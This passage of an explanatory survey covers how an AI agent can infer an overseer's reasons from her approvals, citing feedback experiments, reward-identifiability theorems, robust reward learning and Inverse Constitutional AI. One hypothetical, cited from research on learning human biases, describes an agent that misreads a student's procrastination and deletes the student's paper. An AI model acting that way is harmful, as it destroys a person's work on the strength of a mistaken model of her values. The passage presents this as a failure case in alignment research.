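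MacGlashan and colleagues tested the prediction that feedback on the same action can be positive or negative depending on the agent's earlier behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. In the first two runs, one group's dog behaved badly (straight across the green), another's fairly well (a detour around it) and the third's perfectly. In the third run, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants whose dog had behaved badly gave the first step of that run an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 among those whose dog had already been taking the detour and −10.8 among those whose dog had been perfect. Fatigue can't explain this difference, because all three groups had trained for the same amount of time.

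The results fit the general idea better than they fit the formula. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but it received the most negative feedback on average, though the difference from the group with the perfect dog was not significant. People may have expected some progress by the third run. Ho and colleagues' participants deviated from the formula in the opposite direction, still giving about 0.4 out of 1 for steps that the dog had been getting right for days. Feedback clearly depends on what the learner has been doing, but the exact baseline is uncertain.

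An agent that wants to know the overseer's reasons faces a second unknown, which is what she thinks the agent normally does. Her approval depends on how the action compares with that, and she has to estimate it from the behaviour she happens to have seen.

### Approval that also reflects the overseer's motives

An overseer's verdict may have little to do with the act being judged. If a manager who resents the sales team rejects one of their messages, her rejection is weak evidence that anything was wrong with the message. An agent that allows for this has to work out both whether the act was wrong and whether the overseer is fair at the same time.

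Suppose the agent thinks that an act is wrong with probability 0.5 and that the overseer is fair with probability 0.8. A fair overseer disapproves of wrong acts with probability 0.9 and of harmless ones with probability 0.1. A biased overseer disapproves of either with probability 0.6. Then

P(disapproves | wrong) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84

P(disapproves | harmless) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20

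and after one disapproval

P(wrong | disapproves) = (0.5 × 0.84) / (0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.81.

The same disapproval leads to different conclusions if the agent starts from other beliefs.

| "Wrong" before | "Fair" before | "Wrong" after | "Fair" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

If the agent doubts the overseer from the start, it learns much less about the act. If it was fairly sure the act was harmless, it becomes less sure of that and also trusts the overseer less.

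Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a fuller version of this inference to describe how people interpret an authority's decision to punish. Observers imagine that the authority weighs three things when she considers a response *p*, which may be harsh, mild or nothing:

U(*p*) = α_target·U_target(*p*) + α_justice·U_justice(*p*) + α_self·U_self(*p*)

(Two constants that put the terms on a common scale are left out here.) U_target is the harm to the person she punishes, so it is negative, or zero if she does nothing. U_self is what the response costs her or gains her. U_justice is highest when the punishment is in proportion to the wrong, and falls as it becomes too lenient or too harsh. The weights α are her motives: how far she is biased for or against the target, how much she cares about justice and how selfish she is. She chooses *p* with probability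 proportional to exp(β·U(*p*)), the same exponential rule that Jeon and colleagues use for other kinds of feedback. An observer who sees her choice then updates everything at once:

P(wrongness, α | *p*) ∝ P(*p* | wrongness, α) × P(wrongness, α)

Only the justice term depends on how wrong the act was. If observers think the authority gives justice little weight, they can infer little about the act from her punishment.

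Radkani and colleagues tested the model in three preregistered studies with 1,254 participants in all. To control what participants believed beforehand, they invented societies with unfamiliar acts and penalties. In one, an authority catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of his "jats". Participants rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's motives before and after learning her choice, mostly on seven-point scales.

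In the first study (358 people), participants who knew nothing about the act but believed that the authority cared about justice rated it 1.28 points more wrong when she punished it than when she did nothing. The gap was 0.59 points smaller when the authority didn't particularly care about justice. By these estimates, about half of the effect remained, although Radkani and colleagues describe punishment by such an authority as failing to communicate wrongness. When participants already knew that the act was wrong, they learned about the authority instead, and rated her 2.2 points higher on justice if she punished it than if she did nothing. When they knew it was harmless, they thought her less just if she punished it.

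The second study (535 people) varied whether the authority was the target's ally or competitor. People learned more about the act from an unexpected choice, such as an ally's decision to punish, though this effect was only borderline significant among participants who already believed that the authority was just. The third (361 people) varied how much punishing went against the authority's own interest, and people saw her as less selfish when she acted against it. With its settings fixed using data from the first study, the model predicted how beliefs about wrongness would change in the other two with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for a simple rule based only on the harm to the target. For beliefs about the authority's concern for justice, the correlations were 0.77 for the model and 0.45 for the rule. The model failed to predict that people would rate an authority as more concerned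 with justice when her choice went against her own interest, and as more selfish when her choice was unjust. All the participants were English-speaking American adults reading short stories, so people elsewhere, or people judging real events, may reason differently.

In a fourth study, participants with different starting beliefs read about an authority harshly punishing daxing on four consecutive days. Those who began by trusting the authority and those who began by thinking that daxing was wrong ended up agreeing that it was wrong and that the authority was just. But when one group began by believing that daxing was wrong and the other that it was harmless, they still differed by 2.0 points about daxing afterwards, and they now also differed by 1.7 points about the authority.

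The same thing happens in the simple example above, even when both agents follow Bayes' rule exactly. After four disapprovals of the same kind of act, an agent that started with probabilities of 0.5 for "wrong" and 0.8 for "fair" raises them to 0.95 and 0.91. An agent that started out almost certain the act was harmless, with 0.01 for "wrong", ends with 0.18 for "wrong" and only 0.17 for "fair".

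Similar cases occur outside the laboratory. In an earlier paper also called *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe (2023) cite research on young adults who learned about penalties for sharing music files. The harsher the penalties, the more unethical file sharing seemed to those who had never done it, and the less unethical it seemed to those who had.

An overseer may also anticipate what the agent will infer about her motives and adjust her verdict to look fair. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* models a punisher who imagines how observers will judge her motives and weighs that along with her other aims. An agent that studies its overseer closely gives her a reason to consider how her verdicts will look to it.

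### What listeners infer from praise and blame

The inferences so far go from a known act to what the overseer thinks of it. A listener who knows how someone judges can also reason the other way, from the judgement to the facts. If the assistant knows that the overseer follows rule PE, and she rejects a message containing a client's data, it can conclude that the recipient was outside the firm.

Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference from social evaluation*, studied how well people do this. In one of their stories, Andrew, Amanda and George fail a group assignment, and Andrew blames George more than Amanda. Who didn't try very hard? The listener applies Bayes' rule to the possible causes of the blame:

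P(cause | blame) = P(blame | cause) × P(cause) / Σ P(blame | cause′) × P(cause′)

where the sum runs over all the causes under consideration. Suppose George and Amanda are equally likely to have been the lazy one. Andrew would blame George more with probability 0.8 if George was lazy and 0.3 if Amanda was. The probability that it was George is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73.

Fifty participants read 15 such stories, each focused on one of five factors that affect blame: ability, effort, knowledge, intention and social role. On average they picked the predicted person in 13.2 of the 15 stories, compared with 7.5 expected from guessing, and most participants did so in every story.

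These stories made the inference easier than the agent's usual task, because participants knew from the question which factor to think about. Otherwise, they could not have been sure why Andrew blamed George. George might have been lazier than Amanda, more able, or aware of something she didn't know. Participants showed that they could infer the value of a factor once they knew which one mattered, but the agent also has to work out which one matters.

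Davis and colleagues then moved from simple choices to degrees of praise. In their scenario, someone picks up a coffee for a colleague on the way to work, and the model bases praise on the extra effort this takes. In one example, the whole trip takes 23 units of effort and going straight to the office would have taken 13, so the favour required 10 extra units. High praise therefore suggests a long detour, not just a long walk. Davis and colleagues found that inverting models of this kind accurately predicted what people inferred from praise and blame.

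### When the agent assumes the wrong model

In an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, a robot stopped doing the correct action because its trainer rewarded it for that action. The researchers wanted it to stay put whenever it saw a ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. It learned with TAMER, an algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed reward for that action in that situation. The trainer taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large number, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, and the trainer gave it a single reward. Because this was much smaller than the earlier total, the robot lowered its estimate of the value of staying below that of driving forward, and drove off.

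MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage. Any positive feedback, however small, makes the action more likely, so mild praise cannot make the agent unlearn it. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including two that it failed to learn with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the teaching strategies that COACH supports, so other people might have less success.

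A mistaken feedback model can also make an agent permanently discard the right rationale. For example, the overseer approved the note with one client's name because it was such an improvement on complete files. The note is short, contains private data and goes to an outsider. If the assistant takes her approval to mean "this message is fine" and assumes that she makes no slips, it will eliminate every rule that the note breaks, namely P, E and her actual rule, PE. PE then has zero probability, which no later verdict can raise. If the assistant allows for slips, PE survives, but becomes less probable each time she approves another message of this kind for being an improvement.

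Collecting more verdicts doesn't necessarily correct such errors. Suppose the overseer in the numerical example is biased, and disapproves of six out of ten acts of a certain kind whether or not they are wrong. An agent that assumes she is fair multiplies the odds of "wrong" by 9 for each disapproval and divides them by 9 for each approval. Six disapprovals and four approvals leave odds of 81 to 1, so the agent is 99 per cent sure that these acts are wrong, even though her verdicts don't depend on whether they are. An agent that starts with "fair" at 0.8 does much better with the same ten verdicts. Because a fair overseer would hardly ever be so inconsistent, the agent's belief in "fair" drops to 0.08, and its belief in "wrong" ends up at 0.54, almost where it began.

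The second agent avoids the mistake only because it already considered bias possible. Its caution also makes it update too little when the overseer is fair. A single disapproval should then raise the probability of "wrong" from 0.5 to 0.9, but this agent raises it only to 0.81.

The experiments also show how developers can test a feedback model before choosing it. MacGlashan and colleagues kept the action the same and changed what the learner had done before. A developer could similarly show an overseer the same draft after a week of bad drafts and after a week of good ones. If her verdict changes, she is judging drafts against what she has become used to, and the agent should not treat her approval as a fixed property of the draft. Showing her the same message under different senders' names would reveal whether she favours some of them. These tests work because the developer controls what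 she sees. An agent that has only a record of past verdicts, in which nobody controlled the mix of drafts and senders, may be unable to tell whether she rejected a draft because of a strict rule or a bad mood.

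## What approval alone can determine

Even if the assistant's feedback model is correct, so that moods and motives no longer mislead it, the overseer's verdicts may not contain enough information for it to work out her rule. Sometimes the assistant has too few verdicts, and sometimes no number of them would be enough.

### The information in a few verdicts

Information theory measures what a verdict contributes in *bits*. One bit is what the agent learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally probable beforehand. Picking out one of seven equally probable rules takes log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. If the overseer makes no slips and will disapprove of a message with probability *p*, her verdict carries an average of

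H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

The agent learns nothing from a verdict when it already knows what she will say. All seven rules agree about messages with all three features or none, so the assistant's record of her verdicts on such messages can't show which rule she uses, however many verdicts it contains.

The short note that takes a client's data out of the firm has P and E but not L. Three of the seven rules predict disapproval, so *p* is 3/7 and her verdict provides 0.985 bits, about a third of what the assistant needs and close to the one-bit maximum for a yes or no. A message with P alone would provide only 0.59 bits, because the assistant was already fairly sure that she would approve. If she gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, her verdict on the short note provides only 0.52 bits.

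The assistant can identify the rule from her verdicts on three well-chosen messages. It takes a message with all three features and shows her three versions, each with one feature removed. She approves of a version exactly when the missing feature belongs to her rule. If her rule is PE, she rejects the version without L and approves of the other two, and no other rule on the list produces those answers. Three messages with a single feature each would have been a worse choice, because she would have approved of all of them and the assistant could not have told PE from PL, EL or PEL.

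The three verdicts identify her rule only because the list of possible rules is so short. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign a verdict to each of the eight kinds of message. If her rule could be any of these, the assistant could infer nothing about one kind from her verdicts on the others, so it would need her verdict on all eight. With 20 features, it needs only 20 verdicts if her rule has the same form as those on the list, but 1,048,576 if any rule is possible. So most of what the assistant appears to learn from three verdicts comes from its own assumption about how her reasons combine.

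Verdicts can occasionally show that the overseer's rule is missing from the assistant's list. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, and the seven listed rules account for seven of them. If the overseer rejected all three versions, as she would if she tolerated any single fault but not two together, the assistant would know that her rule was not on the list. Most unlisted rules would produce one of the other seven patterns, so the assistant would not notice the omission.

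### What unlimited data leave open

Drafting a message takes one step. In longer tasks, the agent has to infer a reward for every step. Skalse and colleagues worked out which aspects of the reward different kinds of data cannot determine, even in unlimited amounts.

They treat a source of data as a function *f* that turns the overseer's true reward function R\* into what the agent observes. With unlimited data, a sensible agent arrives at some R′ for which *f*(R′) = *f*(R\*), and it has no grounds for choosing among the reward functions that satisfy this. They describe what the agent wants to compute, such as the best behaviour, as another function *g*. The data are good enough for that purpose if

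*f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂) implies *g*(R₁) = *g*(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. Further processing can't repair a gap: if two reward functions produce the same data, they also produce the same result for anything that the agent computes from those data.

Two kinds of gap turn up repeatedly. In *potential shaping*, each situation *s* gets an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), with Φ = 0 where the task ends, and the reward function changes to

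R₂(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R₁(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Each step adds the discounted number assigned to the situation it leads to and subtracts the number for the situation it leaves. Over a whole episode, the intermediate numbers cancel out.

For example, an assistant turns a blank page into a draft, which earns 0, and then sends the draft, which earns 1. With γ = 0.9, the total is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Now let Φ be 5 for the draft and 0 elsewhere. Drafting earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, sending earns 1 − 5 = −4, and the total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 again. Deleting the draft, which used to earn 0, now earns −5, so sending is still better by 1. The best behaviour is the same, but the two functions describe overseers with very different reasons. The first overseer wants the client to get the message and cares about the draft only as a means, while the second likes drafts for their own sake and dislikes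 losing them.

The other gap, *redistribution over successor states*, concerns actions with uncertain results. If S′ is the situation that happens to follow, the rewards of the separate outcomes can change in any way that preserves their average:

E[R₂(*s*, *a*, S′)] = E[R₁(*s*, *a*, S′)] for every *s* and *a*.

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for the main sources. In every row, the rewards of steps that can never happen are also undetermined.

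| Unlimited data | What they leave open | Enough to find optimal behaviour in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratings of whole episodes | potential shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting situation | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting situation | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | nothing | yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of stretches of any length | the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which of them are zero | not always |
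| Noisily optimal behaviour | potential shaping and redistribution | yes |
| Optimal behaviour | any change that keeps the same actions optimal | yes |

It may seem odd that an overseer who makes mistakes gives away more than one who never does. Suppose she compares a single step with doing nothing, and her choices follow the exponential formula from the first section. Her preference for the step with probability *q* then gives its reward exactly:

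R = (1/β) log(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

At β = 1, a step the overseer prefers 73 per cent of the time is worth 1, and a step she prefers 88 per cent of the time is worth 2. An overseer who never made mistakes would prefer both every time, so the agent would never learn that the second was worth twice as much as the first.

Knowing only the order of the rewards isn't enough when chance is involved. If an action earns 4 for certain and a gamble earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, the gamble is better on average. If the 4 were a 6, the certain reward would be better, although the order of the three rewards would be the same. Noiseless comparisons of what happened can't distinguish these cases. If the person giving approval could also compare gambles, her comparisons would determine the rewards up to scale and shaping. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy data depends on the particular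 formula assumed for the noise. The agent also has to know β, since otherwise it can infer only the product of β and R.

Optimal behaviour leaves the most open. Skalse and colleagues assume that the expert sometimes takes each of the optimal actions and never takes any other. R₂ then remains possible if there is some set of numbers Ψ(*s*) for which

E[R₂(*s*, *a*, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(*s*) for every *s* and *a*,

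with equality exactly when *a* is optimal under the true reward function. Ψ(*s*) is simply what situation *s* is worth under R₂. An optimal action has to achieve that value, and any other action has to fall short of it, but it may fall short by a hundredth of a point or by a million.

The contrast between optimal and noisily optimal behaviour reappears when a person is still discovering what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sees such a person's choices but not the rewards she gets from them. If the agent assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which choice is best. It cannot reliably estimate the size of the rewards, because for every method there is some person for whom the total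 error keeps growing in proportion to time. If she instead chooses by the exponential formula, using estimates that improve with experience, the agent can recover the rewards from how often she picks each option, provided it knows the sum of the rewards.

These results don't depend much on Skalse and colleagues' assumption that the environment has finitely many situations and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for one kind of noisily optimal behaviour to far more general environments, including continuous ones. There too, rewards that differ only by potential shaping produce the same behaviour.

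### Two corollaries about approval

No row in the table is a verdict on a single action, but two corollaries of the theorems above cover that case.

*Corollary 1 (derivation).* Suppose the overseer approves of an action exactly when it is optimal under her own reward function, and the agent knows her verdict on every action in every situation. Her verdicts then give the agent the same information as the behaviour of an expert who sometimes takes each optimal action and never takes any other, because both reveal the set of optimal actions in each situation. Skalse and colleagues prove that these sets determine the reward function up to changes that keep the same actions optimal, so the agent can infer her reward function from her verdicts only up to those changes.

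An overseer who says yes or no to every possible action reveals no more about her reward function than one who demonstrates all the best ways to do the task. Approval may still be much easier to give, because she only has to recognise good actions, not perform them. But the agent can't learn from her "no" how bad an action is. She says no to both a slightly clumsy thank-you note and a leaked client file if a better option was available in each case. The agent therefore can't use her verdicts alone to weigh a small chance of a leak against the usefulness of a message.

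*Corollary 2 (derivation).* Suppose she grades each action by its optimal advantage,

A\*(*s*, *a*) = Q\*(*s*, *a*) − V\*(*s*),

where Q\* and V\* are the values of the action and of the situation if everything afterwards goes as well as possible. The best action gets 0, and every other action gets a negative grade equal to what it loses. These grades reveal exactly what noisily optimal behaviour reveals. A noisily optimal person takes action *a* with a probability π(*a* | *s*) proportional to exp(βA\*(*s*, *a*)), so the grades determine her behaviour. Because the best action has an advantage of 0, her behaviour also determines the grades:

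A\*(*s*, *a*) = (1/β) [log π(*a* | *s*) − max log π(*a′* | *s*)],

where the maximum covers all actions *a′*. For example, if β is 1 and she sends a message 88 per cent of the time and holds it back 12 per cent of the time, holding it back has an advantage of log(0.12/0.88), or about −2. Since the agent can compute either from the other, they leave the same things open. Skalse and colleagues prove directly that the optimal advantage leaves open potential shaping and redistribution.

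An agent can therefore learn from graded approval how bad an action is. It can't learn from the grades whether the overseer values a step for itself or for what it leads to, as with the drafts, or which result of a risky action she hoped for.

The theorem also applies when she grades relative to any other way of behaving, such as the learner's usual behaviour in MacGlashan and colleagues' model, as long as the agent knows which one she is using.

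### When the environment changes

Redistributing reward between an action's possible outcomes does no harm as long as the odds of those outcomes stay the same. Suppose the assistant can send a notice to a shared inbox, where either the sales team or the legal team will read it, each with probability 0.5. One reward function gives 10 if sales reads it and 0 if legal does, and another gives the reverse. Under both, the average value of sending the notice is 5, so an overseer with either reward function would always give the action the same grade.

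Then the firm changes the rota, and sales reads nine notices out of ten. The action is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 under one reward function and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 under the other. If the alternative is a phone call worth 5, an agent with the wrong function makes the wrong choice, even though it learned from unlimited, perfectly accurate grades.

The error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the agent's reward function gives *x* when sales reads the notice and *y* when legal does. It fits the old grades if 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 5, and it gives the action an average value of 100 under the new rota if 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 100. The solution is *x* = 123.75 and *y* = −113.75, and the equations can still be solved if 100 is replaced by any other number. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed and any chosen value, some reward function fits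 the old data perfectly and gives the action that average value in the new environment. The theorem covers all data that leave redistribution open, including graded approval and both kinds of expert behaviour.

The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome. If the reward function can depend only on the situation and the action, redistribution disappears, and so does this problem. But engineers can't remove the problem just by choosing this simpler form, because if the overseer cares who reads the notice, the simpler form leaves out something she cares about.

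She could also rate each notice after finding out who read it. Ratings of complete episodes rule out redistribution, since a 10 and a 0 are visibly different. But rating afterwards conflicts with MONA's rule of judging each step before its results are known. A judgement made beforehand averages over the possible results, so it does not show which of them she wanted. Another remedy is to watch her in several environments with different odds, which eliminates some of the rival functions.

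A change in the overseer's attitude to time can have a similar effect. The theorems assume that she discounts the future by the same factor γ at each step. But people often prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, while preferring 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies people who discount in this and other uneven ways. Even unlimited observations of their behaviour generally do not determine what would be best for them under a different form of discounting. An agent that wanted to help such a person act on steadier preferences might therefore lack the information to do so.

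### Separating values from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how the overseer's reward function leads to her verdicts. In practice it has a simplified model, and Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have one that is completely free of error (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Nor can the agent learn both the overseer's values and her typical mistakes from her behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

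Suppose we describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skills, biases and blind spots. The agent knows her behaviour π perfectly and looks for a pair with *p*(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes them fit, such as one that produces π whatever the reward function is. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Whatever the agent does to serve her, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function compatible with her behaviour.

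Approvals, like other behaviour, can have more than one explanation. An overseer may keep approving messages with a client's data in an attachment because she doesn't mind the data being there, or because she never opens attachments. Either reason would produce the same approvals indefinitely, but whether the assistant should warn her about the data depends on which one is true.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and compare the sensible account of a person with some absurd ones:

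- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants only to behave exactly as she does, and she succeeds at every moment.
- She wants to avoid behaving as she does, and at every moment she does the opposite of what she wants.

A program for any of these accounts needs a description of her behaviour and a few extra instructions. Every pair that fits has to generate the same behaviour, so no pair's program can be much shorter. The absurd accounts are therefore among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. The sensible account also has a mirror image, in which she wants the opposite of everything we think she wants and pursues it with perfectly reversed competence. Its program is longer than the sensible account's only by the instructions for two minus signs. In this version, the overseer of the messages wants client data to leak and gets every verdict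 wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. They call this a conjecture and offer three arguments for it. First, a full account of someone's biases has to include many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. Third, people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple recipe for working out someone's values from their behaviour, and have not found one.

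The conjecture is the weakest part of the case. There are reasons to think the sensible account is complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that generates it might contain the person's real values and biases. The same reasoning would apply to physics, where "everything happens exactly as it did" also fits all the observations, yet few physicists conclude that simplicity can't guide them to the laws of nature. But even if the conjecture is false, the sensible account would be simpler than its mirror image by only two minus signs, a difference so small that the choice of programming language could reverse it.

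An agent that only has to predict her verdicts can ignore the problem, because all these accounts predict the same verdicts. But to warn her about the attachment, it has to know which of her verdicts she would regard as mistakes.

To find that out, it needs assumptions that don't come from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and point out that people must already have them, since people often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few modest assumptions would be enough. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. If an agent attributes this to a weakness for immediate pleasure, it might conclude that the student enjoys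 long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that her plans are close to optimal or that the agent already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. Either of these added assumptions excludes the mirror image. Their demonstrators were simulated agents on a small grid with rewards and hazards. Some were shortsighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how they planned. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. In 2019, at least, a slightly wrong model of a person often did better than a flexible one learned from data.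 Much of the loss came from the network, so the result reflects the limits of the tools of the time more than a problem with the assumptions.

Once the agent knows someone's biases, they can help it infer what she wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so the agent learns nothing about the rewards from her choice. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so her choice shows which one that is. As with noisy comparisons, the agent can learn from the mistake only if it knows how she makes mistakes.

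### Acting well without knowing the reward function

If the data leave several reward functions open, most methods pick one and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that nothing justifies this choice and that it gives no indication of how badly things could go. They propose to keep the whole *feasible set* F, which contains every reward function that fits the feedback, and to choose the option *x* with the smallest loss in the worst case:

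minimise over *x* the quantity max L(*r*, *x*), where the maximum covers all *r* in F.

L(*r*, *x*) is what the agent would lose by choosing *x* if *r* were the true reward function. Lazzati and Metelli call the resulting worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task. Skalse and colleagues' test shows only whether the data are good enough, but uninformativeness also measures how far they fall short. A developer can compare this number with the loss she is willing to accept.

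With the earlier stakes, sending a welcome message scores 1, sending an unwelcome one scores −10, and holding back scores 0. For the six kinds of message with one or two of the features, some rules predict approval and others disapproval. Sending such a message could lose 10, while holding it back could lose at most 1, so the assistant holds it back. The assistant is no more useful than the cautious one described earlier until the three well-chosen verdicts leave only one rule, which reduces the worst-case loss to 0.

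Lazzati and Metelli demonstrated their algorithm, Rob-ReL, on a simulated person called Alice. She values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and an agent has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The correct answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, each a single demonstration or comparison, the algorithm calculated that the answer could lie between −0.62 and 1.02. It returned the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. If the agent had picked an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback, it could have been wrong by about 1.64.

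The range includes negative numbers, so the agent couldn't be sure which way of driving Alice preferred. The algorithm halved the worst possible error and reported its size, but only more feedback could have made the answer useful. The algorithm also assumes that the feasible set contains the true reward function, so a wrong feedback model can invalidate the guarantee. It ignores how plausible each function in the set is, so a far-fetched one can determine what the agent does.

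### From the reward function to the reasons

Even if the agent knows the overseer's reward function exactly, including its −1 for messages with both P and E, it can't tell how her reasons combine, because the same function fits the colleague who tolerates one fault per message.

The features themselves may also be proxies for what an overseer cares about. One overseer might object to client data leaving the firm because outsiders could use it for fraud, and another because the firm's contracts forbid it. As long as every contract has that clause and every outsider poses some risk, the two overseers agree about every message, so one reward function describes them both.

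Now a new client signs a contract that allows the firm to share its data with an outside auditor. The overseer who was worried about contracts no longer objects to sending the auditor a file, but the overseer who was worried about fraud still does. The reward function gives −1 for both overseers because it has no entry for what a contract permits. The agent could add one, but the old verdicts would not help it fill in the new values. An agent that knew only the overseer's complete reward function would have to ask her about the auditor, while an agent that knew her reason could work out the answer.

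## Recovering reasons from an existing record of approvals

Suppose the overseer has left the firm and can no longer answer a question about the auditor, so the assistant has only a file of her past decisions. Developers of language models are often in the same position, because the people whose judgements make up a public dataset are anonymous or long gone. The developers can still search the record for features that correlate with approval.

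Two recent methods recover reasons from judgements of AI answers. Both work on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. A record of separate approvals can often be turned into such pairs. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this with Reddit upvotes in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, keeping a pair of comments only if one had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other.

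### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers use its judgements for training. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the process backwards. They start with the judgements and look for the constitution *c* that maximises

agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*ₘ(*c*)), with at most *n* principles in *c*.

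Here *p*ₒ stands for the original choices and *p*ₘ(*c*) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two coincide. The search has five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair and the choice a person made, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for every pair.
2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings, since the model proposes many of them more than once.
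3. The algorithm keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for the first answer, votes for the second or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The algorithm drops principles that are relevant to less than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*.

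The last two steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed them, performance fell on every dataset they tried. This makes sense because a proposal from the first step is only a plausible explanation of a single choice.

Testing whether the method finds the right principles requires data with known reasons. One set of 30 pairs, made for this purpose, followed three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often closely matched the rules behind the data.

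Nobody knows the true reasons behind real human choices. Even agreement with those choices is hard to interpret, because a modern language model already shares many common preferences and can reproduce ordinary choices without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every human judgement they took from the AlpacaEval dataset. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66 per cent of the choices in 65 new pairs. The constitution must have carried information about the choices, since GPT-4o's own preferences favoured the opposite ones. But the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so their usefulness depended on the model using them.

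### What a record can measure

Inverse Constitutional AI looks only for principles that explain the choices. Movva and colleagues also ask what the choices could have revealed. They call a feature a *measurable preference* if it differs between the two answers in a pair, and an *expressed preference* if it also predicts which answer people choose.

If the two drafts in each pair in the overseer's file had the same tone, the file would contain no evidence about whether she cared about tone. An analyst who found no principle about tone might conclude that she was indifferent to it, when she never had a chance to show a preference.

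The reasons that can be recovered from a record of approvals depend heavily on where the answers came from. The datasets PRISM and Community Alignment used the same instructions, and in both, people started conversations about values with an AI. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers expressing diverse values, so the answers share a style but differ in content, such as whether they mention social justice or the environment. PRISM can therefore show what people think of refusals, while Community Alignment is better suited to showing what they think of environmental advice.

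### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Movva and colleagues' method can recover reasons without having a language model guess at them. It first turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but in a form no human can read.

A *sparse autoencoder* makes it readable. This small neural network learns to turn its input into a list of numbers, most of them zero, and to reconstruct the input from that list. Because only a few numbers can be nonzero at a time, each one tends to capture a recognisable pattern. Here the list has 32 numbers, or features, and about four are nonzero for a typical pair. A positive value means that the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second does.

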